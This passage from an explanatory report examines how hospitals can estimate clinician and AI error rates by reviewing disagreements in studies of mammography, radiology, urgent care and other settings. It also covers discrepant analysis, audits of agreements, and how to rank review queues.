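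| Radiologists sent it to the conference anyway | 8,032 | 5,454 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 20 | 25 |

The control group comes closest to a silent run. In that group, 25 of 5,454 disagreements, or about one in 220, revealed a cancer that the AI had tagged as normal. The published figures do not include a matching count of the radiologists' misses. The AI rated 3,140 examinations as highly suspicious, but the figures do not show how many of these the radiologists had called normal. Even with that number, the selective labels problem would remain, because the AI's rating was hidden and so could not prompt a recall.

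The control group was also partly exposed to the AI's output, because the "normal" tags appeared in the radiologists' list of cases before they chose a program. Some radiologists read the tagged cases in the AI program and switched to another program for the rest. This left more of the suspicious mammograms in the control group, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their statistical analysis to correct for it.

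Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 in the control group but 1.3 in the AI group. Perhaps radiologists in the AI group looked less carefully when they saw the normal tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that tag, compared with 30 on those the AI had not classified. But the two groups had only 45 such cancers in total, and the difference could also come from chance or from the way radiologists chose their cases.

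Comparing the 204 cancers with the 20 does not show whether the radiologists or the AI made more mistakes, because the two counts depend on different thresholds. The system used one model that rarely called a cancer normal and another that rarely flagged a healthy woman. Its makers set the cut-offs to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. The AI gave no verdict on the rest, so it could not disagree with the radiologists about them. Neither count includes cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed, which would be found only later.

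An AI that is less accurate than humans overall can still expose their errors if it gives a verdict only on the cases where it is confident. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an earlier version of this approach on past mammograms. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone detected 84.6% of cancers and raised more false alarms than the average radiologist, who detected 87.2%. When the team used the AI's verdict only where it was confident, and the radiologist's everywhere else, the detection rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's alone, with fewer false alarms. The test probably overstates the detection rates of both the AI and the radiologists, since it included only cancers that the screening programme had found.

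In PRAIM, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The recall rate was about the same. These figures are good evidence that the alerts helped radiologists, but to measure disagreement, a programme needs to keep the first readings independent of the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one way to do this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram that the AI gives a risk score of 10 then goes to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists can see that result.

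### Re-reading radiology reports

A hospital can also run an AI on scans that radiologists have already reported, so the AI cannot have influenced the reports. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tried this with 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software looked for abnormalities in each image, extracted the findings from the written report, and flagged cases where it found something important in the image that the report did not seem to mention.

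The software flagged disagreements on 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by the software's maker reviewed them all and picked out 47 with a missed finding that could affect the patient's care. Radiologists at the two hospitals confirmed 35 of these: 25 possible lung nodules, six cases of air around the lung and four areas of clouded lung. So only 0.7% of the disagreements revealed an important human error.

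Most of the other flags were false alarms by the AI or concerned findings that did not matter. Some arose because the software could not match a report's wording to a specific finding. In a sample of 529 flagged cases, 94 of the reports used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease". The hospitals' radiologists rejected 12 of the 47 selected cases, usually because they were not sure the finding was there. In three cases, the patient's earlier scans showed the finding was old and unchanged. The vendor's radiologist had no access to those scans.

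Even with such low precision, the review took the vendor's radiologist less than five hours in total, at about three seconds per case, or roughly eight minutes per confirmed error. The radiologist could work this quickly because most false alarms were obvious from the image, but may have dismissed some real errors at that speed.

A narrower search can be far more precise. Topff and colleagues cite a study by Cavallo and colleagues in which software searched emergency CT scans only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended the reports for 34 of them, a precision of 68%.

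People also miss more when they are looking for something else. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* (Brin, Gilat and colleagues, 2025) used 1,534 CT scans of the heart from an Israeli hospital. Doctors had ordered the scans for heart problems, but such scans sometimes also show blood clots in the lungs (pulmonary emboli). Radiologists wrote their reports without AI. An AI then searched the images for clots, and a separate program searched the reports for mentions of them.

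The AI and the report disagreed on 17 scans. A specialist and a trainee re-read these together without knowing either result.

| What the re-reading found | Scans |
|---|---|
| A clot that the original report had missed | 10 |
| No clot, so the AI was wrong | 5 |
| A clot that the report did mention, but the report-reading program had overlooked | 2 |

More than half of the disagreements therefore revealed a human error. The two software errors would have counted as human errors if nobody had rechecked the reports. All ten missed clots were in the smaller branches of the lung arteries, and doctors disagree about how much the smallest clots matter. The AI's reported sensitivity of 100% means little, because nobody reviewed the scans where neither the AI nor the report found a clot.

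*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The AI and the report differed on 546 scans (84%). A senior chest radiologist reviewed those scans and sided with the original report on all but two.

The comparison rule explains part of this result. The AI and the report had to match on the presence, number, size and location of nodules, so a small difference in measurement counted as a disagreement. In 206 of the 546 scans, the differences would not affect the patient's care. The team classed those in the other 340 as differences over "actionable" nodules, which it generally defined as 6 mm or larger. But its examples of missed actionable nodules include one of 4 mm and one of 2 mm, so some of those differences may also be trivial.

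The radiologists could also see the AI's output while writing their reports. If the AI pointed out a nodule that a radiologist had overlooked, the radiologist could add it, which removed the disagreement. The remaining disagreements were mostly suggestions that the radiologists had ignored or rejected. Because the radiologists and the AI differed so often, Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues think that many of the radiologists did not rely on it. But the study cannot show how many nodules the radiologists would have missed without the AI. The reviewer also knew which findings were the AI's and worked in the same department as the study team.

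### Advice on diagnosis and treatment

Reviewing a scan usually means answering a narrow question, such as whether a clot is present. A consultation involves several decisions, and reviewing it takes much longer. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits to an American online urgent care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group. Before each visit, an AI questioned the patient by text chat and read the medical record. It then proposed a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician spoke to the patient by video and made the actual decisions.

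Physicians could see the AI's output by scrolling down in the record, but nobody knows how many did. The team counted a disagreement if the AI and the physician differed on the type of diagnosis, the drug or its dose, the laboratory tests or the referral. This happened in 199 visits, or 43%. Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 of the 262 agreements.

At least two reviewers scored each plan as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful, and a third reviewer joined if their scores were far apart. With the agreements weighted to make up for their smaller sample, the AI's plan scored higher in 20.8% of all visits, the physician's scored higher in 11.3%, and the two scored the same in 67.9%.

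An overseer learns more from the number of disagreements that involved a poor plan. In 111 of the 199 disagreements, the two plans got different scores and at least one was inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI's plan was better in 71 of these (about 36% of all disagreements), which pointed to a physician's error, and the physician's was better in 40 (about 20%), which pointed to an AI error. In a few of the 111, both plans were poor. In the other 44% of disagreements, the plans scored the same or both were at least reasonable.

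The physicians' most common mistakes were not ordering a test, treating without enough evidence, and departing from guidelines, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection. They also failed to send some patients for an in-person examination. The AI's most common mistake was sending patients to an emergency department unnecessarily.

In about three in ten of the cases where the physician did better, it was because the physician had information the AI lacked. Some patients told the physician something they had not mentioned in the chat, or contradicted what they had written there. In other cases, the physician could see the problem on video, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye.

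The reviewers could tell which plan came from the AI because the two had different formats. K Health, the company that makes the AI, funded the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication. This could have tilted the scores towards the AI. The plans were also difficult to judge, and 114 of the 199 disagreements needed a third reviewer. At about 20 minutes per review, reviewing the disagreements took roughly 170 hours, or more than 50 minutes each, not counting the reviewers' discussions.

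A trial in Kenya tested the effect of showing clinicians a similar kind of advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI. Clinical officers are health workers with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The AI, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the notes as the officer entered them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant it had found a critical problem.

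A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the outputs that came with a red alert.

| Panel's view of the AI's output | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The panel judged 91.8% of the outputs entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The 91.8% is not the share of alerts that revealed a human error, because advice can be safe even when the officer's own plan was fine. An alert may also concern incomplete notes, since the AI had only what the officer had typed.

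The review panel also judged that 71.6% of decisions were "not justified". According to the caption of the paper's diagram of these cases, this refers to the officer's decision to follow or not follow the AI's advice. It is not the share of alerts or of officers' original plans that were wrong.

The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, officers who had followed at least some of the advice made another 484 unjustified decisions, probably because many of them left out a part that mattered. The 71.6% is of little use for a silent run, because there is no advice to follow.

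The panel reviewed only red alerts, so its review cannot show how often the AI displayed a green signal when the officer had made a dangerous mistake.

The alerts did not clearly improve patients' health. The trial counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm or a serious lapse in care, such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused about one more.

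The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a smaller benefit. The panel did find better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the AI group when it reviewed 2,000 consultations. In an earlier rollout of a similar tool in the same network, clinicians who saw the AI's output also made fewer errors than a comparison group for whom it was hidden. Many mistakes in primary care do no lasting harm, because most patients get better anyway. An overseer can therefore find many real errors through disagreements without being able to show that correcting them would change outcomes.

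### Unusual orders

An overseer can look for human errors without an AI that gives advice. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built software that learned what clinicians usually do and flagged departures from it. They used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients at a hospital in the Pittsburgh area. For each drug and laboratory test, a model estimated how likely clinicians were to order it for a patient in a given condition. If x is the patient's condition and y is what the clinicians did, the anomaly score is:

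anomaly score = 1 − P(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the estimated probability of that action for such a patient. Suppose that 97% of similar patients receive levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, but nobody has ordered it for this one. The probability of no order is 0.03, so the alert score is 0.97. The software recalculates the score with the next day's data and uses the lower of the two, so the score falls if new test results make the missing order look normal.

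The team trained the models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and applied them to patients from 2005 and 2006, whose clinicians never saw the alerts. Fifteen physicians then reviewed 222 alerts, three per alert. A majority found 121 of them (55%) useful and would have acted on 114. The share was highest for alerts about missing laboratory tests (66%), followed by drugs that the software suggested stopping (49%) and drugs that it suggested ordering (40%).

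One useful alert concerned a patient who had taken levothyroxine before surgery. The hospital had ordered a week's supply, but the patient stayed longer than expected and nobody renewed the order when it ran out. Another alert mistakenly recommended heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who was going back to surgery because of bleeding. The bleeding was recorded only in the doctors' written notes, which the software did not read.

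The 55% probably overstates how well the method would work on a ward. The team chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates and favoured those with high scores. The reviewers also saw the alert before giving their opinion, and a useful reminder does not always mean that someone made a mistake. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and agreement on usefulness ranged from 59% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair.

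If most of the hospital's doctors make the same mistake, the software will learn to treat it as normal and may flag a doctor who does the right thing. An AI with its own medical knowledge may avoid this problem.

### Why the results differ

The table compares what reviewers found in each set of disagreements. The percentages are shares of the disagreements reviewed. For PRAIM, the outcome was a cancer diagnosis rather than a reviewer's opinion.

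| Study | Could clinicians see the AI's output? | Disagreements | Human errors found | AI errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues, alerts | Yes | 2,233 | 204 missed cancers (9%) | Unknown |
| Eisemann and colleagues, control group, "normal" tags | Partly | 5,454 | 1,137 recalls without cancer (21%) | 25 missed cancers (0.5%) |
| Topff and colleagues | No | 5,289 | 35 (0.7%) | Most of the rest, but not counted |
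| Brin and colleagues | No | 17 | 10 (59%) | 5 (29%) |
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues | Yes | 546 | 2 at most (0.4%) | Nearly all, many of them minor |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Yes, if they scrolled down | 199 | About 71 (36%) | About 40 (20%) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Yes | 1,000 | Not counted | 42 unsafe or inappropriate outputs (4%) |
| Hauskrecht and colleagues | No | 222 | 121 useful alerts (55%) | Not counted |

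The rule for flagging cases probably accounts for much of the variation. The clearest evidence comes from Hauskrecht and colleagues, because they compared weak and strong alerts from the same software on the same kind of patients. Reviewers found 25% of the weakest alerts useful and 66% of the strongest. A hospital can therefore raise the share of useful alerts by showing only the stronger ones, although it will usually miss more errors.

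Precision also depends on how often humans make mistakes that the AI can detect. In the urgent care study, the AI's plan was better in 40.8% of visits for urinary symptoms and the physician's in 9.2%. For vaginal symptoms, each was better in 14.4%. The clinic, the AI and the reviewers were the same, so the difference probably lies in the decisions themselves. With urinary infections, physicians often skipped a urine test that the guidelines call for, which an AI can easily catch. Similarly, radiologists examining the heart are more likely to miss a small clot in the lung than chest specialists are to miss a nodule they are looking for.

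Missing information shifts the results in the opposite direction, towards more AI errors. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with cardiologists on ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The AI and the cardiologists differed on 113 of the 625 scans for which both gave a clear result. Disagreement was more common in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known heart disease. Nobody judged who was right, so these may have been harder cases. But in a separate survey, cardiologists mainly blamed such disagreements on the AI's inability to consider the patient's history and other illnesses. If they are right, reviewers of disagreements will find more AI errors, or at least more false leads, on wards with complicated patients.

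Some designs can find only one kind of error. Topff and colleagues flagged findings that the AI detected and the report did not mention, but never the reverse. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* describes the same choice for bleeding in the brain, with a specialist reviewing only the head scans on which the AI had detected a bleed that the report did not mention. This suits an audit of radiologists, but a hospital that used such a log to decide whether the AI was safe would overlook the AI's most dangerous errors, the bleeds that the radiologist saw and the AI missed.

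A drawback of showing the AI's output is that it can remove human errors from the final record, as may have happened with the lung nodules. But showing it also leads to tests that would not otherwise take place. PRAIM could confirm 204 cancers because radiologists acted on the alerts.

The results can also depend on who reviews the disagreements and what standard they use. Reviewers who judge by written guidelines will tend to favour an AI that follows them closely, as the rules did in the Bucharest antibiotic study. In the urgent care study, employees of the AI's maker took part in the review, and the AI did better. At Massachusetts General, a hospital radiologist judged the hospital's own reports, and the radiologists did far better. Both results may be correct, but in each case the reviewers knew which side they were judging. Of the studies in the table that relied on expert review, only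 the one by Brin and colleagues hid both the AI's result and the original report from the reviewers, and it had just 17 disagreements.

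## Errors that agreement hides

Reviewers who check only the disagreements and count every agreement as correct will underestimate the AI's error rate. In the invented hospital with 10,000 prescriptions, the disagreements contain 400 AI errors, so these reviewers would report an error rate of 4%. The true rate is 5%, because the agreements contain another 100 errors. With the improved AI, they would report 1.6% when the true rate is 2.6%. They would also overstate the improvement, reporting a 60% fall in errors when the real fall was 48%.

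The first AI and the doctors agreed on 81% of prescriptions. Suppose experts review all the disagreements, and the team also counts the cases where the AI was right or the difference was acceptable as agreements. "Agreement after expert review" is then 96%. This figure sounds more rigorous than 81%, but nobody has checked any of the 8,100 original agreements.

Medical laboratories evaluated new tests this way for years, under the name *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. Most of the methods needed for a silent run came from the long debate about it.

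### The dispute over chlamydia tests

In the 1990s, laboratories were evaluating new chlamydia tests that copied the bacterium's genetic material until there was enough to detect. The usual standard was culture, growing the bacteria from a patient's specimen, but culture misses some infections. When the new test was positive and culture was negative, the new test was often right, so counting the result as a false alarm understated its accuracy.

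Errors in the reference standard can badly distort how accurate a test appears. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite an invented example in which a test that detects 98% of infections appears to detect only 67.1%.

Discrepant analysis was meant to correct this. The laboratory ran a further test on specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on culture. If the further test was also positive, the laboratory reclassified the patient as infected and recalculated the new test's accuracy. Critics, including Alula Hadgu and William Miller, objected that the choice of specimens to retest depended on the new test's own results. Infections that both tests had missed remained undetected, and every correction favoured the new test.

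Green, Black and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, partly defended discrepant analysis by comparing its bias with the bias from treating culture results as correct. Its estimates of specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test clears, had only a small bias, generally less than culture's. The accuracy of its estimates of sensitivity, the share of infected people whom a test detects, depended critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

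An invented example shows why. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have chlamydia. The new test detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 uninfected patients. Culture detects 80 of the infected. Both tests detect 72 of the infected patients, only the new test detects 18, only culture detects 8, and both miss 2. The further test is always right. In the last column of the table, culture also gives false positives for 9 uninfected patients whom the new test clears.

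| Estimate for the new test | Culture has no false positives | Culture has 9 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity judged by culture | 90% | 81% |
| Sensitivity after discrepant analysis | 92% | 84% |
| True specificity | 99% | 99% |
| Specificity judged by culture | 97% | 97% |
| Specificity after discrepant analysis | 99% | 99% |

Discrepant analysis corrects the specificity because it stops counting 18 real infections as false alarms. Its effect on sensitivity is less predictable. If culture has no false positives, culture alone happens to give the right sensitivity, and discrepant analysis makes the estimate worse by adding the 18 infections that the new test found but not the 2 that it missed. If culture has 9 false positives, they count as infections that the new test missed, and nobody retests them because the new test was negative. The estimate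 from discrepant analysis is then still wrong, but closer to the truth than the estimate from culture alone.

Hawkins and colleagues reached the same conclusion algebraically. The corrected figures are always at least as favorable to the test as the uncorrected ones, but either set can be closer to the truth. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the method usually makes a test look better than it is.

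### The FDA's example

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, asked its advisory panels about the problem in February 1998 and published its final guidance in 2007. That guidance, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect standard. It isn't legally binding, but it tells companies not to submit figures calculated this way.

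It includes an invented example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. Each patient gets a new test and an older, imperfect one. The reader also knows which patients have the disease, which a real laboratory would not.

| New test | Older test | Patients | Which test was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | Both, for 1 patient |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | The older test, for all 5 |
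| Negative | Positive | 4 | The older test for 3, the new test for 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | Both, for 6 patients |

The tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A laboratory using discrepant resolution would retest the other 9 and find that the new test was right about 8 of them. It would then correct the older test's result for those 8, raising the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. In the revised table, the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 97.8%, but it actually detects 44 of 51, or 86.3%.

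Seven of the new test's eight errors are in cases where the tests agree, so the disagreements include only one, a far smaller share than in the invented hospital.

This procedure can only raise agreement, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the result. With 9 disagreements, four or five flips on average would favor the new test, and agreement would rise to about 98%.

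Retesting the disagreements does show which test is right more often. Among them, the older test made 8 errors and the new one made 1. The difference of seven is the same across all cases, because shared errors add equally to both totals. But the older test made eight times as many errors among the disagreements and less than twice as many overall, where the totals are 15 and 8. A hospital that has reviewed only disagreements can likewise say whether its AI made fewer errors than its doctors, but it can't say that the AI "halved the error rate".

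Not all laboratories followed the FDA's advice. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022), an evaluation from Chinese hospitals, reports 100% sensitivity for detecting chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution". The researchers had used DNA sequencing to determine the correct result for the 11 urine samples on which Xpert and another test disagreed. Infections that both tests missed could not have lowered the reported sensitivity.

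### Auditing the agreements

Reviewing some of the agreements too can reveal these errors. The FDA describes a design in which reviewers check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. Hawkins and colleagues worked out the statistics for this design and credit the idea to a 1998 proposal by Meier.

An *audit of agreements* gives the share of sampled agreements that contain an error. Multiplying this share by the number of agreements estimates how many errors are hidden in all of them:

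estimated AI errors = errors found in the disagreements + (errors found in the sample / agreements sampled) × all agreements

If reviewers in the invented hospital open 500 of the first AI's 8,100 agreements at random, they can expect to find about 6 errors. The estimate is then:

400 + (6 / 500) × 8,100 ≈ 400 + 97 = 497

The true number is 500. A real audit would often be further off, because a random sample could easily contain 3 errors or 10. The usual formula for the standard error of the hidden total, where r is the share of errors in the sample, n is the sample size and N is the number of agreements, gives:

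N × √(r(1 − r) / n) = 8,100 × √(0.012 × 0.988 / 500) ≈ 39

Going two standard errors either way gives a range of about 20 to 175 hidden errors. This method is unreliable when the sample contains so few errors, and its range tends to be too low. A score interval, which the FDA uses in its examples, works better for rare events and gives about 45 to 210.

The AI therefore made between about 445 and 610 errors, an error rate of 4.4% to 6.1%. This range excludes the 4% that the team would have reported without an audit. The coverage of AI errors is between 66% and 90%.

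The same 500 reviews also improve the estimate of the doctors' errors, because the doctors also made every shared error. Their estimated total rises from the 900 errors found in disagreements to about 997.

The audit matters more as the AI improves. With the improved AI, 500 reviews would again turn up about 6 errors. The range for hidden errors would be similar, at about 45 to 215, but the disagreements would contain only 160 AI errors, so coverage could be as low as 43% or as high as 78%. The hospital would have to review 2,000 agreements instead of 500 to roughly halve the width of the range.

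Finding no errors in the sample doesn't prove that none exist. If reviewers check 500 of 8,100 agreements and find nothing wrong, there could still be about 50 hidden errors. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the sample size gives the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with finding none. Here that rate is 0.6%, or about 50 of the 8,100 agreements.

The sample of agreements has to be random. If the team audits only agreements that someone has already reopened, for instance after a complaint, and scales up the result, it will greatly overestimate the total number of errors. If it audits the cases with the tidiest records because they are quickest to review, it will probably underestimate the total.

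Reviewers do not have to check every disagreement either. In an example, Hawkins and colleagues divide 3,000 specimens into four groups by their results on an older test and a new one: both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. They check 200 specimens from each group, multiply the share found to be infected by the group's size, and add up the results. This puts the new test's sensitivity at 95.6%, compared with 90% when judged by the older test alone. They calculate that random checking without the four groups would need about 1,450 checks, instead of 800, to be equally precise.

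Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, are more cautious about designs of this kind. After reviewing 209 articles on evaluating medical tests without a complete and perfect standard, they say that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended, and that more research is needed on whether adding a sample of agreements removes enough of the bias. The arithmetic is sound if the sample is random and the reviewers are right. But reviewers are often wrong, and their mistakes do more damage in an audit of agreements than in a review of disagreements.

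### Reviewers' mistakes in the audit

The reviewer described earlier spots 90% of real errors but wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable actions. Among the 500 sampled agreements, about 6 contain a real error and 494 do not. The reviewer would report about 30 errors, of which about 25 would be false. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of about 490 hidden errors, when the true number is 100. This audit would be worse than none, because assuming no hidden errors would be closer to the truth.

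With two reviewers and a third to settle their differences, the audit would report about 10 errors, again assuming that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. The scaled estimate would be about 155, which is much better but still too high. It therefore makes sense to check every reported error again, against later test results if there are any, since checking so few cases takes little time.

If the hospital knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can also correct the total mathematically. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list seven methods for this. In the audit with one reviewer, 6% of the sampled agreements looked like errors. Subtracting the 5% false alarm rate and dividing by 0.85 (the 90% detection rate minus the same 5%) gives about 1.2%, which is the true rate. But if the hospital thought the false alarm rate was 4%, it would get 2.4%, twice the true rate. The correction is only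 useful if the reviewers' accuracy has been measured very precisely.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and approve errors they would have made themselves. The FDA says that a study like this has to judge the test against a reference standard, meaning the best available way to find out the truth, and that a weaker standard gives little or no usable information about the test's performance. An expert panel can supply the standard if it agrees on its criteria independently of the new test's results, preferably in advance. Even a good panel will miss errors caused by facts that nobody recorded, so an expert audit gives only a minimum count of these errors.

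### Using an error rate that is already known

A team that already knows how often one side is wrong can sometimes estimate the hidden errors without reviewing any cases where the two sides agree. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) used this idea in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* to compare two versions of a model. They worked for Medtronic, which makes heart monitors that doctors implant under the skin. When a monitor detects atrial fibrillation (AF), a common irregular heart rhythm, it sends a two-minute ECG to a neural network, which screens out false alarms before a clinician sees them. The researchers had retrained this network to screen out more false alarms.

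Both versions classified 4,302 episodes from 771 patients and disagreed on 307. Only the old version detected AF in 272 of these, and the new version alone detected it in the other 35. Experts adjudicated only these 307 episodes, 93% fewer than a full review would have required.

Both versions were right about the same episodes wherever they agreed. Any difference between their accuracy therefore comes from the 307 episodes, and the team could add it to the old version's known accuracy:

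new specificity = old specificity + (extra episodes without AF that the new version got right / all episodes without AF)

The formula for sensitivity is the same, but with episodes that did contain AF. The method needs three figures from earlier work. In a previous study, the old version had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 72.7%, and 61.5% of the episodes contained AF. If that last share still held, 1,657 of the 4,302 episodes had no AF. The published results imply that the new version got about 245 more of these right than the old one did:

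72.7% + 245 / 1,657 ≈ 87.5%

By the same method, its sensitivity was 99.1%.

To check these results, the team had experts label all 1,372 episodes in a second dataset, from different patients.

| New version | Episodes adjudicated | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discordant pair analysis | 307 | 99.1% (98.5–99.6%) | 87.5% (83.9–92.0%) |
| Full review of the second dataset | 1,372 | 99.1% (98.2–99.7%) | 88.9% (86.2–91.2%) |

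The range for specificity was about 8 percentage points wide with discordant pair analysis and 5 with the full review. That seems a modest loss of precision for adjudicating less than a quarter as many episodes. The wider range allows for chance and for a different share of AF episodes, but it leaves out an important source of uncertainty because it treats the old version's sensitivity and specificity as known. Musgrove and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test what happens if those two figures are wrong.

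At least one of the three inputs seems to have been wrong. In the second dataset, the old version had a specificity of 81.4%, well above the assumed 72.7%, but the patients were different, so this alone is weak evidence. The first dataset doesn't fit the inputs either. If all three had been right, the old version should have classified about 3,065 of the 4,302 episodes as AF, but it classified only 2,912. One explanation is that only about 56% of the episodes contained AF, in which case the new version's specificity was about 86%. Another is that the old version's specificity was about 82%, which would put the new version's at about 97%, well outside the published range. The close match between the two rows of the table may therefore be partly due to luck.

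The improvement is much more certain than the final accuracy. The new version was right in about 280 of the 307 episodes where the two versions differed, and this count does not depend on any of the three inputs.

In a silent run, the doctors would take the place of the old version:

AI errors = all human errors + AI-only errors − human-only errors

For the first AI in the invented hospital, this gives 1,000 + 300 − 800 = 500, and for the improved AI it gives 1,000 + 60 − 800 = 260. Both results are correct. The first number is the weak point, because few hospitals know how often their doctors are wrong. If this hospital believed that its doctors made 800 errors instead of 1,000, it would conclude that the first AI made 300 errors and the improved AI made 60.

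A hospital could measure its doctors' error rate once, by reviewing all the disagreements and auditing the agreements in its first silent run. When the supplier later updates the AI, the hospital could run the new version on the same cases and review only the new disagreements, because the doctors' actions in those cases, and so their number of errors, have not changed. New cases would need a fresh audit, since the error rate could differ, for instance because of new staff or sicker patients.

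## Choosing which cases reviewers see

A disagreement rate becomes hours of somebody's work. In the invented hospital, the first AI and the doctors disagreed on 1,900 of 10,000 prescriptions. At 10 minutes a case, one reviewer would need about 317 hours to read them all, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work. The 1,900 cases include 400 AI errors, so finding each one takes about 48 minutes:

minutes per error found = minutes per case / precision

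With the improved AI, the queue falls to 1,660 cases and 277 hours, but it contains only 160 AI errors, and each now takes about 104 minutes to find. A team auditing the doctors finds 900 human errors in each queue, at about 21 minutes per error with the first AI and 18 with the improved one. Having two reviewers read every case doubles the total hours and the time per error.

The ten-minute figure is only a guess. In the studies described earlier, a radiologist dismissed false alarms on chest X-rays in about three seconds each, while reviewing a disagreement about an urgent care visit took more than 50 minutes. An organisation should time a few dozen of its own cases before it promises to review everything.

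Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a break-even rule for checking financial briefs. If a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, checking saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27/600). By the same reasoning, the hospital with the improved AI should review its whole queue if finding an AI error is worth at least 104 minutes of a reviewer's time.

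Most organisations can't review everything. Suppose the hospital has time for 1,100 reviews of the first AI's cases, or about 183 hours. If it reserves 500 for the audit of agreements, 600 remain for the 1,900 disagreements, so someone has to choose which disagreements to review.

### Ways to rank or thin the queue

Choosing at random is the simplest method. The reviewers would find about 126 of the 400 AI errors, so coverage would fall from 80% to 25%. But the hospital could still estimate the total, because 126 errors in 600 cases implies about 400 in 1,900. Any other method finds more of some errors and fewer of others, so the hospital can't scale up its results in this way. Choosing some cases at random is therefore worthwhile even when a ranking decides the rest.

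Ranking disagreements by possible harm puts the worst cases first. Suppose 300 of the disagreements involve dangerous drugs, and these contain 50 of the AI errors. If reviewers open all 300 and then 300 others at random, they find all 50 of the dangerous errors, compared with about 16 if they choose every case at random. They find about 116 AI errors in total, slightly fewer than with a purely random choice, and overall coverage falls to 23%. That small drop is worth accepting to catch the most harmful errors.

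Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine harm with three other considerations:

review value = risk × fixability × harm / cost

Risk is the estimated chance that an answer is wrong, and fixability is how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence. The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and reviewers had capacity for 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value, which also accounts for fixability, both filled almost all 144 places with wrong answers. But the evidence was sufficient to correct only about 43 of the errors in the risk-only queue, compared with 102 in the review-value queue.

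The review-value queue achieved this gain by leaving out errors that were hard to fix. In one run, it included 93% of the wrong numbers but none of the 60 answers that overstated a claim's scope. It also left more harm unreviewed than the risk-only queue, because the errors the researchers rated as more harmful were usually harder to fix. In a silent run, nobody needs to correct the AI's proposal, so the formula should usually omit fixability. Fixability matters more in an audit of doctors whose patients are still in treatment.

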